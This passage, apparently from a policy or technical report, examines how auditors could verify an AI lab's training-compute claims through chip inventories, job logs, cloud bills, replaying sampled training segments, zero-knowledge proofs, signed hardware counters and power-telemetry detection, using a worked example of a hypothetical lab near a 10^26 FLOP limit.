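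5. Compare the sum with invoices, cloud bills and electricity use.
6. Publish the result with an estimate of its error.

### A lab with 100,000 chips

Suppose a lab says that its new model took at most 10^26 FLOP to train. It did all the work on the model within 100 days. During that time it owned 60,000 H100s and rented 40,000 more, so it had 240 million chip-hours available. Its records divide them like this:

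| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 60 million |
| Serving customers | 90 million |
| Other research | 66 million |
| Idle | 16 million |
| No record | 8 million |

The model's own jobs averaged 40% of the 16-bit peak rate, after allowing for lost time. That gives 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the lab had instead claimed at least 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor could ignore the last four rows, because any other work would only raise the total. She would only need to confirm that the 60 million chip-hours were real, that they went into this model, and that they averaged at least 37.5% of the peak rate.

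For the at-most claim, the auditor has to check every row, because any of them could contain work that belongs in the total. The gap between 8.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP equals about 10 million chip-hours at the same utilization, so the auditor has to show that no more than 10 million of the other 180 million chip-hours went into the model. The 8 million with no record fit within that limit, leaving only about 2 million. If a tenth of the "other research" also generated training data for the new model, the total could be as high as 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and the claim could be false.

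A small error in utilization would also use up much of the allowance. If the true average was 42%, the model's own jobs used 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the allowance shrinks to about 7 million chip-hours, which is less than the number of chip-hours the lab can't account for. So the auditor should also calculate the total from the active parameters and training tokens.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the declared chips stayed there. For rented chips, an auditor would read the contracts and ask the suppliers to confirm them.

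The auditor can't skip the small sites. In the example, an undeclared site with 5,000 H100s could have supplied 12 million chip-hours in 100 days, enough on its own to invalidate the lab's claim. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about that size could carry out a large training run together. This is partly why they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good check on a lab's own list.

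The lab's chip list needs accurate start dates as well as accurate counts. If 10,000 chips started work two weeks later than listed, the lab had 3.4 million fewer chip-hours than the auditor thinks, and she may search for computation that never happened. If the lab built its model on one it had trained a year earlier, she also needs the chip list and logs from that year.

Counting a lab's chips can't prove that it has none elsewhere. But Scher and Thiergart were writing mainly about treaties, where the cheater might be a government with enormous resources. A company would find it harder to hide a cluster because it has outside suppliers, audited accounts and employees who can leave. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well.

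### Matching jobs to the model

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, every log entry records the chip type, the chip-hours, the time window and the user or owner. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Work | Other fields |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, with links to any jobs and AI agents it started and to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Model, tokens and whether the output feeds into training |
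| Internal use of models | The same, with links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, tokens and links to the work it monitored |

For the last three kinds, the company also keeps transcripts, except where it has promised not to retain the data.

Research entries have no field for the model. This is a serious gap if the auditor wants the total compute for one model, though it hardly matters if she only wants the total for research. She could fill the gap by tracing the released weights back through the jobs that saved each earlier copy, to the random numbers that training started from. She would count every job in this chain, plus the jobs that produced the model's practice attempts or its private training data, which the links and the "feeds into training" field should help her find. This count would leave out most failed runs, because no job in the chain loads their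 results.

The fields also omit number format and utilization, so they give chip-hours but not FLOP. An auditor of a single run would want those two fields added.

Idle chips are a particular problem for auditors. Dean and Larsen count a chip as idle if it is switched off or unused, which includes spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Their example company has 7% of its compute idle. They describe this figure as an estimate, whereas the other categories come from logged jobs. If a company estimates idle time by subtracting its logged work from its inventory, any job missing from the log is counted as idle time, and the totals still add up.

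The invented lab's table avoids this by separating idle hours from hours with no record. To put an hour in the idle row, the lab would have to show evidence of why it was idle, such as a repair ticket or a delivery date. Hours without that evidence would stay in the no-record row and count against the lab.

### Inspections and bills

Dean and Larsen want each company to publish a disclosure as often as every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects that the company says don't make its models more capable. The company would choose the projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If 10% of that compute went to mislabelled projects, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%.

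The same arithmetic applies to the invented lab. The 8 million hours with no record leave an allowance of about 2 million hours for mislabelled work among the other 172 million. An auditor who picked hours at random and looked up the job behind each one would need to check about 230 for a 95% chance of catching mislabelling above that allowance. If she first traced 6 million of the unrecorded hours to harmless work, the allowance would rise to 8 million and she would need to check only about 65. Finding lost records first may therefore reduce the total work of the audit.

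These odds hold only if the auditor recognises mislabelled work when she sees it. A job that generates practice problems for the new model may look a lot like one that generates them for an experiment. To tell them apart, she would need to read the code and talk to the people who ran it.

The lab's own software writes the logs. The auditor can't rely on counters on the chips to check them, because an operator with enough control can reset or forge the counters, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains. The auditor should therefore compare the logs with records that the lab doesn't write.

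Checking the logs against bills works well for rented chips. At $2.50 an hour, the lab's 96 million rented chip-hours would cost $240 million. If the lab left 10 million of those hours out of its logs, its bills would be $25 million higher than the cost of the logged hours.

Electricity records are less helpful. At full power, the lab's own chips would use about 198 gigawatt-hours over the 100 days, including the servers and cooling. Ten million hours of undeclared work would add at most 14 gigawatt-hours, or 7%. The meter could detect that, but the auditor doesn't know to within 7% how much energy the declared work should have used, because chips draw less than their rated power by an amount that depends on the job. Finer measurements might reduce this uncertainty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declared work against the current that the chips draw.

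### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme could verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company ordered to slow down would have a lot to gain by cheating. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

The 6% is a forecast of how well a proposed audit would work, and no company has tried the full scheme. It rests on Dean and Larsen's analysis of how a company might cheat and how auditors might respond. They published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". I'd treat the 6% as a target for designing audits. The figure also depends on an accurate chip inventory, since a company that hid a tenth of its chips would cause an error larger than 6% however carefully auditors checked the rest.

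Even if the 6% error figure is right, an audit that accurate would be much more useful for checking some claims than others. The example company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes its models more capable, and would cut that to 19% under the plan to slow down. That difference is large enough that an audit with a 6% error could easily detect it.

One training run is a much smaller share of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, the hypothetical lab could misattribute 14.4 million chip-hours, more than the 10 million it can spare. The problem is worse for a large company. By the earlier estimate, 6% of the compute Anthropic could have bought in the third quarter of 2026 is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP.

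The accuracy an auditor needs therefore depends on how far the model is from the limit. If the invented lab's model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the allowance would be 56 million chip-hours, and an error of 14.4 million wouldn't matter. For a model close to the limit, the auditor's error has to be much smaller than 6%, at least for the hours that could have gone into the model.

Parts of the job are easier with only one model to audit. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define which research makes models more capable, but an auditor of a single run doesn't have to decide that. They also have to convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, before adding them up, while the auditor of a single run can calculate the FLOP for each type of chip separately and add the results.

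But the public report would be too coarse for this purpose. "Capabilities R&D" in their example combines final training runs, experiments and data generation, and a 100-day run would span at least eight fortnightly reports. The auditor would have to publish a separate figure for the model.

### What cloud providers can confirm

Many labs rent much of their compute, so someone else already holds some of the records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, looked at what cloud providers can learn from data they mostly collect anyway, for billing and for running their services:

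| Question | Can the provider tell? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Yes, if it checks identities |
| How much compute did a job use? | Probably |
| Was the job large-scale training, or was it running a finished model? | Probably |
| What kind of data went into the training? | Not without access to the customer's code and data |
| Did the customer run a particular safety test? | Not without the same access |

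Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop the necessary techniques, but they list making them hard to evade as an open problem. They also hope that "confidential computing", which protects code and data while a chip is processing them, will one day let customers prove the more detailed facts without revealing their secrets.

A cloud provider's records could be nearly enough to verify a claim that a lab used at least a certain amount of compute. If Microsoft confirmed that a customer had used 60 million H100-hours for one large training job, an auditor would need only the utilization and some evidence linking the job to the model. The records are less useful for verifying that a lab used at most a certain amount, because they cover only that provider's chips. The provider also might not know whether a customer was running a finished model to serve users or to generate training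 data for the next one.

A lab could also split a large run into smaller jobs so that none looked large. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this, given realistic assumptions about what providers can see. Detection would work only if all the jobs were with one provider.

The bigger weakness is that the provider may not be independent of the lab. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so the provider and the lab are the same company. Amazon and Google supply chips to Anthropic and have invested in it. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies compute to itself. That would produce the records, but an auditor should give them about as much weight as the lab's own logs, and less than a bill from a company with no stake in the lab.

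### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, provides the best recent example of how much a leading lab will show outsiders. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including training compute. The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

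METR's effort was fairly modest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. A full compute audit would probably need more people, especially to count chips at several sites.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published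 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. That is roughly what a confidential audit would produce, since outsiders saw figures that the public can't see and published a conclusion about them. But METR was studying the pace of research, and working from data that Anthropic provided is a much weaker check than reconciling that data with chips and bills. Its finding is good evidence that a lab will show its training compute to outsiders it trusts, but weaker evidence that the figures were complete.

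The same project shows why an auditor should publish more than whether a number is above or below a cutoff. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

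A compute audit could easily report only that a model took "below 10^26 FLOP". That would be true of a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and of one that took 9.85 × 10^25, though only the second would need a regulator's attention. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure explain the method, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. For a single model, the auditor should get the lab's agreement before she starts that she can publish the total to two significant figures, the number of unexplained chip-hours and her sample size.

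At the invented lab, the auditor might report that the model took 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, that 2 million chip-hours remained unexplained, and that she inspected 65 randomly chosen chip-hours and found no mislabelled work. She could add that she would have had a 95% chance of finding some if there had been enough to push the total above 10^26 FLOP. None of this would reveal the model's size or training data.

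## Re-running samples of a training run to confirm it took place

The auditor in the previous section worked mainly from records, which a lab could falsify. She can test those records directly by repeating parts of the training. If they are accurate, taking the model the lab saved on Monday and training it with the recorded data and settings should produce the model the lab saved on Tuesday.

For this, the lab has to keep a training transcript: saved copies of the model, the training data in the order it used them, and the settings. The test has five steps:

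1. During training, the lab saves the model's complete state at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each saved state, of each segment's data and of the settings, and gives the hashes to the auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of a file, so the lab can't revise its account later.
3. The auditor picks segments at random.
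4. The lab hands over the files for those segments, and she checks them against the hashes.
5. She loads the state from the start of each segment, repeats the training on machines she trusts, and compares the result with the state the lab saved at the end.

The lab must hand over the hashes before she picks. Otherwise it could prepare honest files for the chosen segments and invent the rest.

The transcript also supplies the token count, which released weights can't. With it, the auditor can calculate the total by the usual formula.

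### From ownership disputes to compute limits

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whoever trained a model could prove it by producing checkpoints saved during training, which someone who had copied only the finished model wouldn't have. The verifier would re-run selected segments of the run, prioritizing those where the weights changed most, and accept small differences in the results.

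A lab hiding a large run is harder to catch than a thief, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a convincing false one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes what a transcript test would need to withstand such a lab, as part of a plan for governments to enforce limits on training. The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and it leaves a secure and efficient version of the test as an open problem. It also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

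Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then tried several tests on real models. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and also examined public models with up to a billion parameters. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 15 million times less than 10^26 FLOP.

Their least compute-intensive test relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a lab says it trained on certain documents during a segment of the run, the model saved at the end of that segment should predict them unusually well. The auditor can check this on 1% of the text without doing any training. This test and a check that the lab didn't choose its starting weights or data order to suit a false account together add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The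 effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

The test is much better at catching overstatement than understatement. It detected when a lab had skipped even a small part of the declared data, but it missed undeclared extra data, because an auditor can't test a model on text she doesn't know about. Re-running the segment did reveal the extra data. An auditor can therefore use the test, which takes little compute, to look for skipped data when a lab claims to have used at least a certain amount of compute, but she has to repeat some of the training to check a claim that the lab used no more than a certain amount.

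Researchers have published forgeries that defeated early versions of these schemes. Later versions resist the known forgeries, but no version that relies on approximate matches is provably secure.

### How many segments to check

Suppose 5% of a transcript's segments are false. An auditor who re-runs 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.95^60, or 5%. If the run has 1,000 equal segments, she repeats 6% of the compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 4.2 million H100-hours at 40% utilization and cost around $10 million at $2.50 an hour.

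The number of checks depends mostly on the share of segments that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of segments, so dividing the same run into 10,000 segments would cut the repeated work to 0.6%. But the lab would have to save ten times as many states. A complete state includes the weights and the running averages that training uses to set the size of each adjustment. At ten bytes per parameter, one state of Reflection's Beam model would take up about 5 terabytes, so 1,000 states would need 5 petabytes and 10,000 would need 50.

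This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of segments are false. If only 1% of 1,000 segments were false, the auditor would need about 260 checks for the same confidence, which means repeating about a quarter of the run. In the earlier example, a developer trained on 83 trillion tokens and declared 50 trillion. If it had spread the hidden tokens evenly, every segment would be false and a single check would expose it. If the false part were confined to one of the 1,000 segments, 60 random checks would have only a 6% chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore also run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for unusually large changes in the weights.

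Focusing checks on suspicious segments can save time, but not reliably. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, ranked training steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of each adjustment, then sampled more heavily from the unusual ones. When the planted errors were steps with a learning rate four times too high, this cut the median audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the number of errors. When the errors were skipped adjustments, which looked normal, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. Both comparisons set the number of checks using knowledge of the planted errors, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

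Their demonstration also shows why repeating 10% of the steps can take much more than 10% of the compute. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, saving its state every five steps, and the auditor's software drew ten steps to check. To check a step in the middle of a five-step segment, the software also had to repeat the segment's earlier steps. It found a false entry at the eighth check, after repeating 34 steps. This took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the whole training phase. Sampling whole segments avoids most of this waste.

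### Why the same training gives different results

Even an honest lab may fail an exact comparison, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a chip that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round to 101. In a training run, the order can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and which part of a chip finishes first. These differences accumulate, so two copies of the same run gradually diverge.

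Low-precision formats make the problem worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model split across two chips with those of the same model split across four. Moving from two chips to four changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in BF16.

One solution is to accept small differences between the re-run and the original. Small acts of tampering could then go undetected, which is dangerous if the auditor is looking for a backdoor, since a few documents may be enough to create one. This matters less for compute totals, because a lab hiding a third of its training would have to hide an enormous amount of data. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% computer code, the re-run differed by more than the usual noise.

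The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. The most complete example seems to be a language model from the company Gensyn, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for 27.8 days. It published the data, a hash for every step and a saved state for every hundredth step, so anyone can repeat part of the run and compare the result bit for bit. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat it. Repeating the whole run on one H100 would take more than three and a half years. Gensyn hopes many volunteers will each check a few steps.

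By the usual formula, the run took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than 10^26. It was also slow. Gensyn's software, which performs additions in the same order on every type of chip, achieved only about 5% utilization, compared with 27% for ordinary optimised software on the same number of chips. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) had reported a slowdown of only around 60% with the same software library on a single A100. Donaghy and colleagues probably found a larger slowdown because they compared the library with faster software.

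Rhyner and colleagues found a cheaper approach for 4-bit training. Products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a chip's 32-bit running total can usually hold their sum exactly, in which case the order makes no difference. Their software checks whether this is so and uses slower, exact arithmetic where it isn't. The table compares these methods with a deterministic version of the training library Megatron Core, whose overhead they also list:

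| Method | Repeats exactly on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | The same chips in the same arrangement | 2% |
| Xia and colleagues | Matching chips and software | 13–50% for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Nvidia or AMD chips, in different arrangements | 12–77%, compared with ordinary 4-bit training |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia and Apple chips and ordinary processors | About 5 times slower |

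These tests were all far smaller than a frontier run. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. Rhyner and colleagues compared Nvidia and AMD chips over just 200 steps.

Whether a lab agreed to the test would depend largely on how much it slowed training. For the hypothetical lab that used 60 million chip-hours on its model, a 2% slowdown would cost about $3 million at $2.50 an hour. If training took five times as long, it would cost an extra $600 million, which no lab is likely to accept. But the method that slows training by only 2% works only if the auditor has a cluster with the same chips in the same arrangement as the lab's.

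### A cluster both sides trust

To repeat a segment, the auditor also needs the saved model, the training data and the code, which labs guard much more closely than their compute totals. Shavit proposes using an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The lab first gives the auditor only hashes of these files. Later it brings the files into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

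The auditor would need a large cluster. If the original run lasted 100 days, repeating 6% of it would take six days on an identical cluster, or 60 days on one a tenth of the size. Borrowing the lab's cluster would be cheaper, but the auditor would then have to make sure the lab couldn't interfere with the results.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the auditor to use fewer chips. The lab repeats a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving the training state more often, and the auditor then picks one of the shorter pieces between saves to repeat herself. A segment that is a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^23 FLOP. If the lab divided it into 100 pieces, 1,000 H100s could repeat one piece in about 42 minutes at 40% utilization. The drawback is that the auditor might pick a correctly reported piece of a segment that is false elsewhere.

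### Reinforcement learning and live tools

Choi and colleagues' protocol relies on fixing the order of the training data before the run begins. A lab can do this for pre-training, where it can choose all the data in advance and commit to it. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

A lab could instead commit to each batch of attempts as soon as the model produced it. The auditor would then need to confirm that the saved model would have written those attempts, and that training on them leads to the next saved state. The first check requires exactly repeatable text generation, which is now possible but slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that produced identical output 1,000 times in a row from a model with 8 billion parameters, but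 lost about 60% of its normal speed. Another team, SGLang, reduced the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

Live tools also make a run harder to repeat, because a web search the model made during an attempt might return something else a month later. The lab would have to record every response, and the auditor would replay the recording without knowing whether it was genuine. A fake recording would hardly affect the compute total, because a model does as much arithmetic on an invented search result as on a real one of the same length. The total is harder to check if the tool was another AI model, because the transcript would contain that model's answers but not the computation that produced them.

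Discarded attempts could leave a larger gap. In the earlier example of a lab that trains on one in four of the tokens its model generates, an auditor who repeated only the attempts the lab kept would count eight of every 14 operations. To find the rest, she would need the lab to commit to the discarded attempts as well.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The lab would express its training as a long list of equations and use cryptography to prove that it had numbers satisfying all of them, without revealing the numbers. Anyone could check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation and uses a kind of exact whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for.

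In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved the full training of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each step took 22 minutes to prove, though the final proof took about a tenth of a second to check. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached language models with 13 billion parameters by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one LoRA fine-tuning step takes between two and just over four minutes on an A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

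At that ratio, proving the invented lab's 60 million chip-hours of training would take 100,000 chips 68 years. Proving only a sample would be much faster. If the run had a million steps, proving 60 of them would take about as long as 60,000 ordinary steps, or 6% of the run. But this assumes that the ratio for LoRA also holds for full training of a much larger model, which is optimistic. Full training changes every weight at every step, so the lab couldn't keep reusing the cryptographic commitment to the original weights.

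In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the whole training of a large language model too computationally demanding to be practical. They instead prove a property of the finished model, such as its loss on texts that an auditor chooses after the lab has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. Because the proof covers only the finished model, it can't verify a compute total. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and a less efficient one trained with 10^26 FLOP could pass the same test.

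### What a passed test proves

If the sampled segments match, the auditor has good evidence that the declared work happened, which is most of what she needs to support a claim that the run used at least a certain amount of compute. She can't be certain about the segments she didn't repeat, and Xia and colleagues caution in *ReplayAudit* that a successful audit doesn't establish the whole training history or how much compute the provider used.

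A passed test can't confirm an at-most claim, because other computation may have contributed to the model. The auditor can prevent the lab from starting with a model it had secretly trained earlier by requiring the transcript to begin from random weights generated by a known formula. But producing the training data may also have taken computation that the transcript doesn't include. In the earlier example of one run with four totals, every segment of the training could pass, even though generating private synthetic data brought the total counted under the European Commission's rules above 10^26 FLOP. To find the missing computation, the auditor would have to account for the lab's other chip-hours.

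To catch undeclared runs, Shavit proposes building software into each chip that would occasionally record a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The lab would have to produce a transcript that explained every hash an inspector found. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more within a month of its end. An owner with unlimited access to a chip might be able to disable the recording, so inspectors would also have to check the chips for physical tampering.

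## Measuring use at the chip, the network and the power supply

Shavit's software would record what each chip held in its memory. To calculate total compute, an auditor would need only a simpler record of how many operations each chip performed. If each of the hypothetical lab's 100,000 chips kept a count that the lab couldn't alter, the auditor could add up the counts and rely much less on the lab's logs.

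### Signed records from the chip

To produce such a record, a chip needs:

- a counter that adds up its operations
- a secret key, stored where the owner can't read it, for signing the count
- attestation, a signed statement of which chip and which firmware (its built-in software) produced the count

The auditor checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. If the lab changes the count after the chip has signed it, the check fails. She also needs the attestation, because a genuine chip with altered firmware could sign a false count.

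Nvidia's H100 has early versions of all of these. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes what the chip contains and why that isn't yet enough:

| Part | In the H100 | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Counts of FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips | Protection from the owner, who can reach the counters through firmware |
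| Key | Fused into the chip at manufacture | Protection from an owner with physical access and a well-equipped laboratory |
| Attestation | Signed reports about the chip and its firmware | Reports that include the count and cover a whole cluster |

The gap in the last row matters most for large training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that Nvidia's confidential computing, which provides the attestation, didn't yet support jobs that use several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In April 2026, Ansari still listed the lack of multi-chip support as the central limitation.

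Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are trying to do more with existing hardware. Their software uses the security keys in processors and AI chips to sign a record of the code and data loaded for training. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this approach may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They don't expect it to withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the chips.

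### Adding the records without double counting

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip passed on only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the true total of 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed:

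1. The operator switches all the chips off and on to clear their memory, and each chip starts its own entry at zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, it sends its whole list too.
3. The receiving chip adds any entries it lacks. If it already has an entry for some chip, it keeps the higher count.

Chip A's list ends up showing 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B. With a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes. When the model leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the list goes with it as a record of the operations used to produce it.

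The receipt wouldn't match the European Commission's total exactly. It would include repeated calculations, which would make it too high. That error would be safe for a claim that a run used at most a certain amount of compute. But the scheme may also miss practice answers that a chip generates and never sends on, which could make the receipt too low.

A lab could also try to reset the count by loading a half-trained model and describing it as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of any large body of imported data and vouch for its origin, or that the chips could block its use until some time has passed. If the chips stopped each run at 10^26 FLOP and blocked imported data for three months, a lab would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting.

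### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues call their full proposal flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It adds a small separate computer, called a guarantee processor, to an AI chip and puts both in an enclosure that protects them from tampering.

The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything else, so all data and instructions going in or out pass through it. It can repeat randomly chosen calculations to check that the chip did what its owner declared. Because the design would be public and much simpler than an AI chip's, outsiders could inspect it for hidden flaws. It would also encrypt the traffic between chips, so nobody could alter a receipt on the way.

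This arrangement addresses much of the labs' concern about secrecy. The processors can combine detailed receipts into one statement, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. To support an upper limit like this, the lab would also need receipts for its other chips, so that the auditor could do the compute accounting described earlier without reading the lab's logs.

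Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to neighbouring chips over its fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Encrypting only the slower traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%. They guess that developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in total costs, or 5% if regulations required it.

Tampering is the most obvious objection, and how serious it is depends on what the hardware is for. A system that enforces rules has to disable a chip before an attacker can get control of it. Verifying past work requires less protection, because the auditor only needs to be able to tell whether someone has opened the enclosure. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough.

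The hypothetical lab could hide at most 10 million chip-hours before its claim became false. To hide that many over 100 days, it would need to remove about 4,200 chips from their enclosures without leaving a trace. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, the lab would only have to open 58. Bigger enclosures are quicker to design and install, but each break-in gives access to more chips.

Petrie and Aarne concede that governments could probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale. Those enclosures protect small security devices, and an enclosure for AI chips would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

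Some people object to the idea because governments could use it for surveillance or control. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several states to approve any new rule, or leaving out enforcement altogether. Verifying a compute claim only requires the version without enforcement, in which the owner sends a receipt for one model and nobody gets the power to switch off a chip. A government could still order companies to hand over receipts, as it already can with logs.

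### Recognising training from the outside

Most AI chips now in use have no guarantee processor, but an auditor could still use outside measurements to check parts of the lab's account, such as whether chips listed as "serving customers" were training a model.

Training looks different from ordinary use because it also runs a backward pass and updates the parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Three studies from 2026 tested whether software could recognise such patterns.

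*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings come from inside the chip, where the owner could forge them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-proof hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. The auditor owns the sensor, which measures changes in current through the magnetic field around the cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, mentioned earlier, used the same kind of sensor for a different purpose. Its software learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of hidden training.

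| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, with up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Workloads | About 150, in 1,404 runs | 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, in 930 five-second recordings | 62 runs over 23.4 hours, with one small language model |
| Main result | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 97% classified correctly as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
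| False alarms | 3.1% of non-training readings | Not separated from other errors in the 97% | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Held out for the test | Whole runs, and in other tests whole chip types and evasion strategies | Whole models, and in other tests evasion strategies | Only the false-alarm results and the continuous monitoring |

(Rahman and Tajdari give slightly different workload counts in different places.)

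These results are less reassuring than they look. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, about 88 of the 2,880 half-minute readings from a chip that served customers all day would be wrongly flagged as training. The last column is better, with a single alarm, but the chip generated text for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. That half hour is too little data to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during text generation.

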